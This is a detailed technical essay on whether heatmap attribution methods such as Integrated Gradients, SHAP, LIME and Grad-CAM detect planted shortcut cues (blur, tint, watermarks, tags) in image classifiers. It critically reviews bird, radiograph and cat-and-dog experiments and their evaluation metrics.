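Even a perfectly displayed heatmap would leave the viewer to guess which property of a region matters. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares a classifier for pointy noses with one for big noses. The input gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all highlight the nose for both. *Explaining in Style* (2021) and *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) describe the same problem with color and propose generating altered versions of the image instead. The problem is especially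 awkward for regional appearance cues, because even if the map highlights a hue-shifted stripe, a viewer who doesn't suspect the hue will look for an object there.

### Baselines that would expose the cue

Integrated Gradients explains a difference between two images, so the choice of the second image largely determines what it can find. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts this as the baseline encoding what counts as the absence of a feature. For the tinted photograph, four baselines give these scores (multiplied by 10,000 for each pixel):

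| Baseline | Object pixel | Background pixel | Total for the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Uniform red value of 0.37 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Blurred copy of the tinted photograph | 0 away from edges | 0 away from edges | 0 |
| The photograph without the tint | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The second baseline, a blurred copy of the photograph, follows the common advice to choose an image on which the model is undecided, but it gives a worse result. The object's score is now more than seven times the background's in absolute value, and the background's score is negative even though the tint pushed the model toward "positive". The blurred copy has the same tint as the photograph, so the tint cancels and only edges remain. This baseline would also fail for a blurred background, since blurring it again changes little.

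The untinted photograph exposes the cue completely. Every pixel gets the same score, and the scores add up to 0.1, the whole effect of the tint. Blur has an equivalent solution, which is to use the sharp original as the baseline. Every pixel that the blur left unchanged then scores zero, so all the attribution falls inside the blurred region. The total is also positive, because blurring raised the output. (Plain sky would still be dark on the map, since blurring doesn't change it.)

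Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show the same effect in a trained network. Their network takes a map of one year's surface temperatures, with 10,512 pixels, and estimates the global average with natural fluctuations removed. Global warming resembles a tint here, a modest change across a picture with strong contrasts between the tropics and the poles. For a simulated map of 2022, the network's estimate was 15.4°C. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients mostly highlighted the band between 55°S and 55°N, in effect explaining why the Earth isn't at 0°C. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, the scores had to account for only 1.3°C of warming. The Himalayas, which had not been prominent before, now stood out, along with eastern Asia and parts of the midlatitude oceans. A second method, Deep SHAP, gave almost identical maps whenever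 the baseline was the same.

Climate scientists know to compare the present with the nineteenth century, but an engineer who has just received a bird classifier doesn't know to subtract a red tint or undo a blur. If she already knew about the tint or blur, she would hardly need a heatmap.

One partial solution is expected gradients, the method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which averages the scores over many baselines drawn from a dataset. If half the images in the dataset have the tint, the average baseline contains half of it, and the tint contributes the same 0.05 (again multiplied by 10,000) to every pixel of a tinted image. In any single map, the object's own colors outweigh this contribution. But if chance determined which images got the tint, as in Zhou and colleagues' design with random labels, averaging the maps of many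 tinted images cancels the objects and leaves the tint. This works only if the engineer keeps the signs and the separate channels, which the standard display discards. If the classes also differ in real content, that content doesn't cancel.

### From the two detectors to trained networks

LIME and Integrated Gradients are likely to share some of their blind spots. Garreau and Mardaoui found that for smooth models, LIME's scores should resemble Integrated Gradients summed over each patch, with LIME's replacement image as the baseline. To test this, they took the five highest-scoring patches from each method and divided the number of patches in both lists by the number in at least one. On CIFAR-10 this overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. For three large networks trained on ImageNet it was between 0.35 and 0.43, where random choice would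 give about 0.05, so the simple formulas describe large networks only loosely.

A competing explanation for blur is that heatmaps tend to trace edges whatever the model does. If so, a blurred background will be dark even when the model isn't a blur detector of the kind described here. Clark and colleagues tested sixteen explanation methods on small images of T- and L-shaped blocks against noisy backgrounds. Popular methods often did no better than random maps or edge filters such as the Laplacian, which process the image without using the model. Adebayo and colleagues found that all four of their attribution methods struggled with blur, but both explanations predict this. Channel summing can't explain the failures on their hand radiographs, which are grayscale.

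The tint calculation depends more heavily on its assumption that the model averages over the whole image. A network could instead detect a tint from any small patch of known color. If all the photographs have white borders, for example, it could detect a pink tint from a few border pixels alone. A correct heatmap would then be sharply localized, with a bright spot on an apparently empty border.

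## Five planted artifacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues planted five artifacts in bird photographs and tested five attribution methods on networks that had learned to use them. Their motivating example was a model that appears superhuman on a hard task until someone notices an artifact introduced during data collection.

The task had to be hard without the artifact, so the researchers trained a ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network with 34 layers, on an existing collection of bird photographs and picked the four pairs of species it confused most: two cormorants, two jaegers, two terns, and the common raven and fish crow. They then downloaded 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr, using 1,000 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. A network trained on all eight species correctly classified only 40 of the 100 fish crows in the test set and labeled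 37 as ravens. The models in the experiments are also ResNet-34s, trained from scratch to separate two classes.

The appendix describes the artifacts, how each might arise by accident, and the strengths used when Zhou and colleagues varied visibility:

| Artifact | Where it is | Possible accidental source | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Outside a circle | Camera motion or artistic editing | Blur with a standard deviation of 2 to 10 pixels |
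| Dimming | Inside a circle, strongest at the center | Time of day or artificial light | Brightness lower by 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Hue shift | Vertical stripe | Errors in color conversion | Shift of 0.05 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Noise | Vertical stripe | Lossy compression or lost data | 2% to 10% of the stripe's pixels replaced |
| Watermark | Random place in a fixed rectangle | A photographer's mark | Letters of 7 to 15 pixels |

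The methods were Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP (called SHAP below). SHAP used the entire test set as baselines, so roughly half of the baselines contained the artifact.

### How much attribution reached the artifact

The first experiment used 100 models, each with a random pair of similar species and a random artifact. The labels were random ($r = 0.5$), so nearly all the attribution should fall inside the effective region for the roughly 70% of models that exceeded 95% accuracy.

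No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average Attr% of 69% on regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A random map would score 40%, so SHAP gained 29 of the 60 points between a random map and a perfect one. The average pixel inside the region received 3.3 times as much attribution as the average pixel outside.

The published paper plots the other scores without giving averages, but Zhou and colleagues gave a few in the first version, from April 2021. The last two columns here follow from the other figures:

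| Methods and artifact | Attr% | Region size | Progress from random to perfect | Inside pixel relative to outside pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all artifacts | 69% | 40% | 48% | 3.3 times |
| SHAP, watermark | 82% | 31% | 74% | 10 times |
| SHAP, blur | 47% | 36% | 17% | 1.6 times |
| All methods, watermark | 56% | 31% | 36% | 2.8 times |
| All methods, blur | 45% | 36% | 14% | 1.5 times |

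Across all methods, the watermark was the easiest artifact to detect and blur the hardest, but SHAP accounts for much of the gap. If the figures for all methods are plain averages, the other four methods averaged about 50% on watermarks and 45% on blur. These scores are 27% and 13% of the way from random to perfect, so the four methods were poor at finding both artifacts.

The first version has no separate averages for dimming, hue and noise. For SHAP, their combined average can be roughly estimated by assuming that each artifact had equal weight in the overall average, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The three would then have averaged about 72% on regions covering about 44% of the image, which is halfway from random to perfect and between the results for the watermark and blur. This suggests that blur is especially difficult, and that a cue isn't necessarily hard to find just because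 it changes a region's appearance instead of adding an object.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the watermark does well because it resembles an object, and convolutional layers are known to learn to locate objects without being trained for it. SHAP has a further advantage they don't discuss, because it multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. White or black lettering differs strongly from most photographs, whereas a blurred patch of sky or foliage has fairly ordinary pixel values.

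The blur results only partly fit the simple blur detector worked out earlier, whose gradient is dark wherever the picture is smooth. That detector would probably score below a random map on a blurred photograph, but the methods here scored slightly above a random map. However, the averages probably also include the unblurred photographs, where a gradient can highlight the background's sharp edges. Averaging the two groups together could hide inverted maps in one of them.

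LIME had the lowest average, 49%. Zhou and colleagues think its segmentation probably failed to isolate the changed pixels. They ran LIME with its default settings, which fill each hidden segment with its average color. Even with perfect segmentation, that fill would leave much of a hue shift or dimming in place.

SmoothGrad could have a similar problem with blur. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the image's range of pixel values, so a blurred background is no longer smooth in the noisy copies. SmoothGrad then computes gradients on these copies, where the noise partly hides the cue. I expect this to hurt more on blur than on large white letters, but I can't confirm that from the published averages.

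### Accuracy and visibility

In the second experiment, Zhou and colleagues computed Attr% at intermediate training epochs, when the models were less accurate. They expected it to rise with accuracy because, with random labels, a model can only improve by making better use of the artifact.

SHAP on watermarks showed the clearest rise. The trends for other combinations of method and artifact were very mild or noisy. This result is useful because it doesn't depend on a method reaching 100%. A method that spreads some attribution everywhere could still track a growing reliance on the cue, but most didn't. The expected rise isn't guaranteed, though, because a half-trained model may already respond to the artifact but have its decision threshold in the wrong place. Its accuracy can then improve without any change in which parts of the image it uses.

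The third experiment required training another 100 models, 20 for each artifact. Within each group of five models, the artifact and its region stayed the same, and only the strength changed. For example, a larger font makes the watermark more visible but doesn't enlarge the rectangle in which it can appear. If the models rely on the artifact equally, a good heatmap should give the same score at every strength.

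Only SHAP's score on watermarks rose consistently with visibility. This is the opposite of what is needed to find unknown artifacts. Zhou and colleagues point out in the workshop version of the paper that people are likely to notice the more visible artifacts anyway when they look through the dataset, so the faint ones matter more.

The other methods' lack of a trend is harder to interpret. The researchers hoped for a flat line close to 100%, but the first experiment makes a line that high unlikely. The description of this experiment also mentions no accuracy threshold. If a network failed to learn a watermark in 7-pixel type, a low score for it would be correct, and some of SHAP's rise could reflect better learning instead of better detection.

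The type of artifact seems to matter more than how easily a person can see it. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels is easy to see, and strengthening an artifact didn't reliably make it easier to identify. Zhou and colleagues' poster therefore doesn't summarize the image results very well when it describes them as a failure to identify "perceptually weak correlations".

### When the bird also predicts the label

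The fourth experiment varied $r$, the probability that an image keeps its original label, from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Zhou and colleagues trained four models for each combination of the six values and five artifacts, 120 in total. Two of each four were trained on similar species, and two on species that are easy to tell apart, such as a tern and a crow. All 120 models exceeded 95% accuracy.

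The researchers compared the heatmaps with the Shapley bound, under which the region should get at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit if the model is nearly perfect.

At $r = 0.8$, for example, a perfect model has 50 points of accuracy above guessing. The changed pixels are credited with all 50 if they come first, and with at least 20 if the rest of the picture comes first, because the rest alone can raise accuracy to at most 80%. The average is at least 35 points, or 70% of the total. For a model that is 95% accurate, the bound is about 67%.

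SHAP's scores for watermarks fell clearly as $r$ rose. Gradient's scores for watermarks also followed the predicted range, but only on images that had a watermark. This trend didn't appear for the other artifacts, even with SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values. Zhou and colleagues also expected lower scores for species that are easy to tell apart, because a model can make better use of the birds themselves, but they found no clear difference.

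They describe the disagreement with the Shapley rule as concerning. I think it is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because SHAP divides a model's output for one image among that image's pixels, while the bound divides a model's accuracy between two large groups of pixels. A method could do the first division correctly and still disagree with the second.

The other reason is how the bound defines accuracy "with only the changed pixels". To avoid testing the model on partly blacked-out images, the appendix by Zhou and colleagues uses this definition for a group of pixels $F$:

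$$a(F) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid F=f}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\mid F=f}\;\mathbb{1}\big[g(x)=y'\big]\Big].$$

Here $g(x)$ is the model's prediction for image $x$, and $f$ is a particular setting of the pixels in $F$. The formula measures how often the model's prediction for one image matches the label of a second image that has the same values at those pixels. If $F$ determines the label, the two images always have the same label, so $a(F)$ equals the model's ordinary accuracy, whether or not the model uses $F$.

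At $r = 1$, both the watermark and the bird determine the label, so the rule gives each half the credit for any perfect model. According to the bound, even a network that tells terns from crows by the birds alone should have half its attribution on the watermark. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is counterintuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable. Scores below the bound at high $r$ may therefore be correct, especially for easily distinguished species, but this ambiguity does not arise at $r = 0.5$.

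### Showing that a cue is missing

In the first version, the average Attr% is 59% for images with an artifact and 56% for images without one. The workshop version says that the presence of a watermark is "consistently" better detected than its absence, but the published paper changes this to "often".

A simple watermark detector illustrates Zhou and colleagues' explanation. Suppose a network outputs 1 if it finds lettering in the rectangle and 0 otherwise. On a marked photograph, hiding the lettering lowers the output to 0, so LIME gives the correct patch a high score. On an unmarked photograph, hiding any patch leaves the output at 0. LIME would have to add a watermark to show that the empty rectangle matters, but it can only hide patches. The gradient doesn't help either, because small changes to individual pixels don't create lettering.

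All the scores for the unmarked photograph are then close to zero. But Attr% and the usual display both rescale the scores, so any small values left may look like an explanation. SHAP should in principle have less trouble, because about half its baseline images contain a watermark, and comparing a photograph with one of those in effect measures what the lettering would have changed.

The paper's introduction gives an example where this error would be dangerous. A cancer center stamps its X-rays with the time, a general hospital doesn't, and the center's images contain many more cancers. A model could learn to call an X-ray healthy because it has no timestamp. If the heatmap for such a prediction highlights some tissue, a doctor may conclude that the model called the X-ray healthy because that tissue looked normal.

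However, absence means different things for different artifacts. An image without a watermark has nothing in the rectangle for a map to highlight, but an image without blur has a detailed background, which a network could easily use as positive evidence for the unblurred class. This may be one reason the average difference is only three points.

### How strict the test is

A heatmap can be useful without an Attr% near 100%, which requires almost all the attribution to fall in the artifact's region. Suppose a watermark region covers 5% of the picture and its pixels are ten times as bright on the map as the others. Most people would spot it immediately, yet Attr% would be only 34%, because the faint attribution over the remaining 95% adds up. By this reasoning, SHAP's 82% on watermarks is good. Its 47% on blur is still poor, because a region that is on average 1.6 times as bright as its surroundings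 would be hard to pick out on a speckled map.

Low resolution also limits Grad-CAM. In a ResNet-34, its map of a 224 by 224 pixel image starts as a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image spreads attribution past the edges of a stripe or rectangle, even if the right cells are highlighted.

The test is lenient about noise, because attribution to the stripe's unchanged pixels also counts as correct.

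The experiments also cover a narrow range of models and cues. Each network was trained on about 2,000 photographs, without the common step of pretraining on a larger collection. All five artifacts have borders, unlike a tint over the whole picture, so a map could in principle reveal the blur by showing the outline of a circle.

### Rehearsing on a known cue

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" before analyzing a real model. Developers first train a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then run the planned explanation method on it and check that the method highlights the feature. This requires one extra training run and some relabeling, and it tests the method on the developer's own kind of images.

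Their own results show how such a rehearsal could mislead. A developer who planted only a watermark would find that SHAP works well and might then trust it to reveal a blurred background. A better rehearsal would use several kinds of artifact, including blur, and would also check images without the artifact. Even then, a pass would be little evidence that the method reveals artifacts nobody thought to plant.

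Searches found no repeat of the bird test on newer networks, though one may exist. Later work on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, has mostly used other tests. *DAVE* (2026) proposes an attribution method for these networks and compares it with Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and others on ImageNet. It measures whether the map's peak and total attribution fall inside a box around the labeled object, and what happens when pixels are deleted. The box is a questionable standard for finding shortcuts, because a correct map of a model that relies on the background would score badly.

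*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) is more relevant. It scores how strongly a transformer responds to patches outside the annotated object, and in some example images the influential patches cover a watermark. Watermarks are again localized cues, and the examples don't include a planted artifact with a known right answer. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides known right answers in its "unit tests" for attribution methods, but its data are synthetic. It is therefore unclear whether SHAP's large gap between watermarks and blur would also appear in a modern transformer trained on real photographs.

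## Tag, stripe and blur in radiographs and dog photographs

Zhou and colleagues' networks had almost nothing to learn except the artifact, but Adebayo and colleagues kept the real labels. They trained networks on three tasks: sorting hand radiographs into five age groups (12,282 training images), grading arthritis in knee radiographs from 0 to 4 (5,778 training images), and telling ten dog breeds apart.

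For each spurious model, one class of images carried the "MGH" tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a Gaussian blur over the background. That class was pre-puberty for the hands and grade 2 for the knees. The researchers used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, a deeper network from the same family as the one in the bird test, but their score tables don't separate the two networks' results.

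They tested Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, and Guided Backpropagation, which they describe as the top-ranked methods from their earlier bird-and-dog test. All four use gradients at the pixels, so the results don't show how LIME or Grad-CAM would perform.

### Four comparisons of heatmaps

There are two kinds of model (spurious and normal) and two kinds of image (with and without the cue). Adebayo and colleagues build their measures from these combinations:

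| Measure | Heatmap | Compared with | Good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | Spurious model, image with the cue | The correct answer | High |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Spurious model, image without the cue | Normal model, same image | Low |
| False alarm (FAM) | Normal model, image with the cue | Spurious model, same image | Low |
| False alarm against ground truth (FAM-GT) | Normal model, image with the cue | The correct answer for the spurious model | Low |

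CCM covers the case where an engineer has no images with the cue. If the defective model's heatmaps look just like a sound model's, she can't detect the defect from them. The two false-alarm measures cover the opposite mistake, where a sound model's heatmap looks like evidence of a shortcut.

Each score is a structural similarity index (SSIM). In its standard form, SSIM slides a small window over two images $a$ and $b$, computes

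$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

at each position, and averages the results. Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for images with values from 0 to 1.

Adebayo and colleagues call similarity scores of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They justify this scale by noting that two images of random noise score below 0.00023 and that even natural images score below 0.005.

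### Tag against blur

The K-SSD scores, for which higher is better, are these:

| Task and cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Knees, tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, blur | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Dogs, tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
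| Dogs, blur | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The highest blur score, 0.35, is below the lowest tag score, 0.47. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can find the tag when the engineer already knows about it, but struggle with blur even then. They report similar results for the tag and the much larger stripes, so a cue doesn't have to be tiny to score well.

However, SSIM makes the tag an easier target than the blur. Suppose a tag covers 2% of a radiograph, and the correct heatmap is white on the tag and black everywhere else. An all-black heatmap misses the tag, but it matches the correct one in nearly every window and scores above 0.95. Faint speckle over the black area, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.05, would lower the score there to about 0.01. So the tag score depends mostly on how close to black the heatmap is outside the tag.

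Suppose a blur covers the outer 80% of the picture, so the correct heatmap is white there and black in the middle. A completely black heatmap has an SSIM of about 0.2. A heatmap that puts all its attribution on the blurred area, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 there, has an Attr% of 100% but an SSIM of only about 0.25, because SSIM penalizes any texture where the correct heatmap is flat.

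Adebayo and colleagues don't give their constants or describe their masks in detail, so the real figures may differ from these. But blur scores between 0.13 and 0.35 are weak evidence that the heatmaps ignored the blurred background. Better evidence comes from the bird photographs, where Attr% for blur was only slightly above the random level. (Cardozo and colleagues also argue that existing evaluations of this kind have serious weaknesses.)

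The effect of SSIM may also help explain Guided Backpropagation's results on the hands, where it was best on the tag and worst on blur. Its maps tend to show sharp lines on an empty background, which suits a small target better than a large flat one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Guided Backpropagation had the highest blur scores on the knees and dogs.

### Two sets of scores that disagree

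The appendix to Adebayo and colleagues' paper contains a second set of tables for the hand radiographs. They label one row "SISM-GT" without defining it. The likeliest reading is "spurious image, spurious model" against ground truth, which would make it the same comparison as K-SSD. For the tag, the two sets roughly agree. For blur, they contradict each other:

| Cue and row label | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
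|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, SISM-GT | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, SISM-GT | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

If the second set is right, three of the four methods matched the correct answer at least as well for blur as for the tag, and there is no blur failure on the hand radiographs to explain. The standard errors of the four SISM-GT blur scores are 0.06 or less, so the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

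The paper's text agrees with the low scores, referring readers to them by number and stating that all the methods struggle with blur. The conference version has the same tag scores but no appendix, so it can't show which blur scores are correct. The public record of the longer paper lists a single version, from December 2022, with no correction. The paper links to code for replicating the findings, and rerunning it on the hand radiographs would be the most direct check.

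The second set may come from an earlier draft that used different masks or rescaled the heatmaps differently. As the black-heatmap example shows, the choice of mask alone can move an SSIM score from 0.2 to above 0.9. But this explanation is a guess, and the undefined label might mean something else.

Another row in the second set, "NISM-SISM", appears to compare the spurious model's heatmaps for the same image without and with the cue. For Guided Backpropagation and blur, this similarity is 0.86, so adding the blur barely changed the heatmap. If that reading is right, most of the 0.92 match with the correct answer probably existed before the blur was added, and even this high score wouldn't be evidence that the method had detected anything. This doesn't apply to Gradient, whose heatmap changed almost completely (similarity 0.0013).

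The blur result for the hands is uncertain because the tables conflict. No other table contradicts the low blur scores for the knees and dogs, so those results hold, subject to the problems with SSIM.

### Images without the cue

CCM is low when the heatmaps of the spurious and normal models differ. For the tag, every method scored 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks except Guided Backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75. For blur, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.71 and the other methods scored 0.22 to 0.38.

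Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal the tag or the stripes on clean images. The scores support this for Guided Backpropagation, but for the other three methods they indicate only weak similarity on the paper's own scale. By the definition of CCM, weak similarity should count in a method's favor. CCM was also lower for blur than for the tag in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and method. Taken at face value, this means the methods reveal a blur shortcut on clean images slightly better than a tag shortcut.

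An engineer might not notice a problem even when the CCM is low. Two sound models with different random seeds may also produce different heatmaps, and the paper doesn't report how similar those are. If two sound models typically score 0.35 against each other, a spurious model that scores 0.35 against a sound one wouldn't stand out. The engineer also has only one model and doesn't know what a sound model's heatmap would look like.

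As with the birds, the small advantage for blur may arise because a model can use a detailed background as evidence against the blurred class, so its heatmap for a clean image may really change.

CCM also describes a harder situation than many engineers face. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so an engineer who has never heard of the tag may still have hundreds of tagged radiographs. Adebayo and colleagues advise examining an image that contains the suspected cue and computing the heatmap for the class associated with that cue. An engineer who looks at many heatmaps for every class will sometimes do this without suspecting anything, but she still has to recognize what the heatmap shows.

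### When a sound model's heatmap marks the tag

The normal models in this test don't rely on the tag, yet their heatmaps for tagged images matched the correct answer for a spurious model with scores above 0.4 in every case. This is FAM-GT, and a useful way to read it is next to K-SSD. Both compare a heatmap of a tagged image with the same correct answer, and the main difference is whether the model relies on the tag. Averaged over the four methods, the scores are:

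| Task | Spurious models (K-SSD) | Normal models (FAM-GT) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Knees | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 |

The dog photographs have the highest K-SSD, but this is weak evidence of detection because a model that ignores the tag scores almost as high. With Gradient, the normal dog models scored higher than the spurious ones, 0.76 against 0.71. The hand radiographs give the clearest evidence that the heatmaps reflect reliance on the tag, but even there, models that don't rely on it still get most of the score.

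Adebayo and colleagues interpret the high FAM-GT as attribution to a tag that the model doesn't use. The score could also be high because a heatmap that is black nearly everywhere has a high SSIM with a small target. Under either interpretation, a K-SSD of 0.7 or 0.8 isn't enough to show that a method detected the shortcut. Random noise scores near zero, so comparing these results with it makes them look better than they are.

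A small attribution to the tag could also be correct, because a tag may shift a normal model's output without changing the predicted class, and the spurious score counts only changes of class. The conference version adds that a normal model may rely on another shortcut in the data, since the check rules out reliance on only the three planted cues.

The FAM scores for blur run from 0.33 to 0.73, so a normal model's heatmap of a blurred image looks fairly similar to a spurious model's. But if the low K-SSD scores are right, the spurious model's heatmap doesn't mark the blur. The two heatmaps may then be similar because both leave the background dark, which isn't a false alarm. FAM-GT would distinguish this from a real false alarm, but the paper doesn't report it for blur.

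### A watermark on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured false alarms without SSIM. They trained small convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs, some of which had the same watermark, a translucent logo and text. In the confounded training set, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark. In the balanced set, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the label. A third set had no watermarks. For each set, they trained five networks on each of five random splits of the data.

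The confounded networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on test images with the same 80/20 pattern. It fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes and to 0.86 when there was no watermark. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

The researchers then made heatmaps of every test image with and without the watermark. They tested Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution (a close relative of Guided Backpropagation) and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The bird test also used Gradient SHAP, but with real photographs as the baseline instead of all zeros. LRP divides the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

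Their measure, relative importance on the watermark (RIW), is the average attribution of the watermark's pixels divided by the average over the whole image:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the absolute attribution of pixel $i$, averaged over the color channels, $W$ is the set of $D_w$ watermark pixels, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the image. A flat heatmap scores 1. RIW is Attr% divided by the share of the picture that the region covers, about 12% here, so an RIW of 1.8 corresponds to an Attr% of about 22%. The averages for images with the watermark are:

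| Training images | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Watermark on half of each class | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| No watermark | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Without the watermark, the same pixels scored between 1.0 and 1.2. The Laplacian edge filter, which doesn't use a model, scored 1.7 on the marked images. An engineer would see the logo about as clearly in a balanced network's heatmap as in a confounded network's, and could easily conclude by mistake that the balanced network relies on a shortcut.

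Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explains. Across the confounded and balanced networks, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70%, depending on the method, while its presence or absence as a predictor of the label in training explained 2% or 3%. When the third group, networks trained without watermarks, was included, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% and the training set 8% to 31%. Most of the training set's larger effect comes from this third group, which gave the watermark the most attribution.

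These percentages apply to this design and would probably change with a different one. The confounded networks relied only partly on the watermark, since they still separated cats from dogs fairly well without it. A network with a spurious score near 1 might differ more from its control.

The networks trained without watermarks are also an imperfect control. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the 80/20 test images, so the unfamiliar logo affected their output, and some of the attribution to it may be correct. The balanced networks are a better control because the logo hardly affected their accuracy. But a balanced network may still use the logo's pixels, for example to subtract the logo from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor, meaning that it is unrelated to the label but helps the model clean up another feature. A heatmap that marks a suppressor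 may correctly describe the network's computation and still mislead an engineer looking for shortcuts.

### Reversing the brightness scale

A watermark has sharp edges and brightens the picture. To separate these two properties, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment, coding the brightest value as 0 and the darkest as 1. The recoded pictures contain the same information, and the networks classified them equally well.

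Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark, as did Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. So these methods had marked the watermark largely because its pixels had high numerical values. This is the black-baseline problem again, since a score that includes the pixel's distance from zero shrinks with the pixel's value. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still marked the watermark, as expected if they are sensitive to edges.

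In a second experiment, the cue was a change in lightness across the whole image. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded set, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The confounded networks relied heavily on the cue, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on the balanced test images.

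A cue that covers the whole image has no region to score, so the researchers compared channels. They divided the total attribution on the lightness channel by the average total for the three channels, so equal attribution across the channels gives a ratio of 1. For every method except Deconvolution, this ratio was higher for brightened images and lower for darkened ones. The pattern was much the same for all three training sets, including the one with no lightness changes.

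Darkness predicted an animal as well as brightness predicted a vehicle, so a correct explanation shouldn't favor one over the other. Average lightness was one third in the darkened images and two thirds in the brightened ones, so a method that multiplies a gradient by the pixel's value would score lightness about twice as high in a brightened image as in a darkened one if the gradients were the same.

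Deconvolution came closer to the right behavior. In the confounded networks, it gave lightness more attribution for both darkened and brightened images, and in the other networks it showed no such difference. This is encouraging for a whole-image cue, but the effect was small, and the method marked the watermark whether or not the watermark predicted the label.

### Does conspicuousness explain the hits and the misses?

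Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends mainly on salience, meaning low-level properties such as high intensity and strong local contrast. This would explain much of the difference in results between the tag and the blur. A tag or a pair of stripes adds strong edges to a picture, while blurring removes them, so a method that mostly traces edges will mark the tag or stripes and leave a blurred background dark in any model. It would seem to detect the first shortcut and miss the second, whether or not the model uses either.

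There is fairly good evidence that explanations can mark a conspicuous cue even when the model doesn't rely on it. Normal and spurious dog models gave almost the same tag scores, and explanations marked the watermark nearly as strongly for the balanced networks as for the confounded ones. However, conspicuousness can't be the only cause, because the spurious models scored 0.16 higher than the normal ones on the hand radiographs. In Birchfield's test, the heatmap's brightest point nearly always fell on a highly conspicuous white square for the shortcut network and never did for the other network. His check looks only at the brightest point, though, so it would miss a fainter false alarm.

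The bird photographs also count against a simple version of the explanation, in which visibility to a person decides how well a method scores. When Zhou and colleagues made the same artifact stronger, only SHAP's scores on watermarks rose consistently. If visibility were decisive, the other methods should have improved too. The reversed brightness scale supports the same objection, because several methods depend on how the image is stored as numbers, so a watermark's attribution can rise or fall even when it looks the same to a person.

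The claim that blurred areas stay dark because they lack edges has less support. Clark and colleagues didn't test blur, so the claim rests on how edge filters behave and on calculations like the one for the simple blur detector. The low K-SSD scores are consistent with it, but SSIM would give even some good heatmaps low scores for blur. Adebayo and colleagues mention another possible cause. Shah and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks often don't highlight the features the networks rely on. That could weaken heatmaps for every cue, but it doesn't explain why they would be worse for blur than for a tag.

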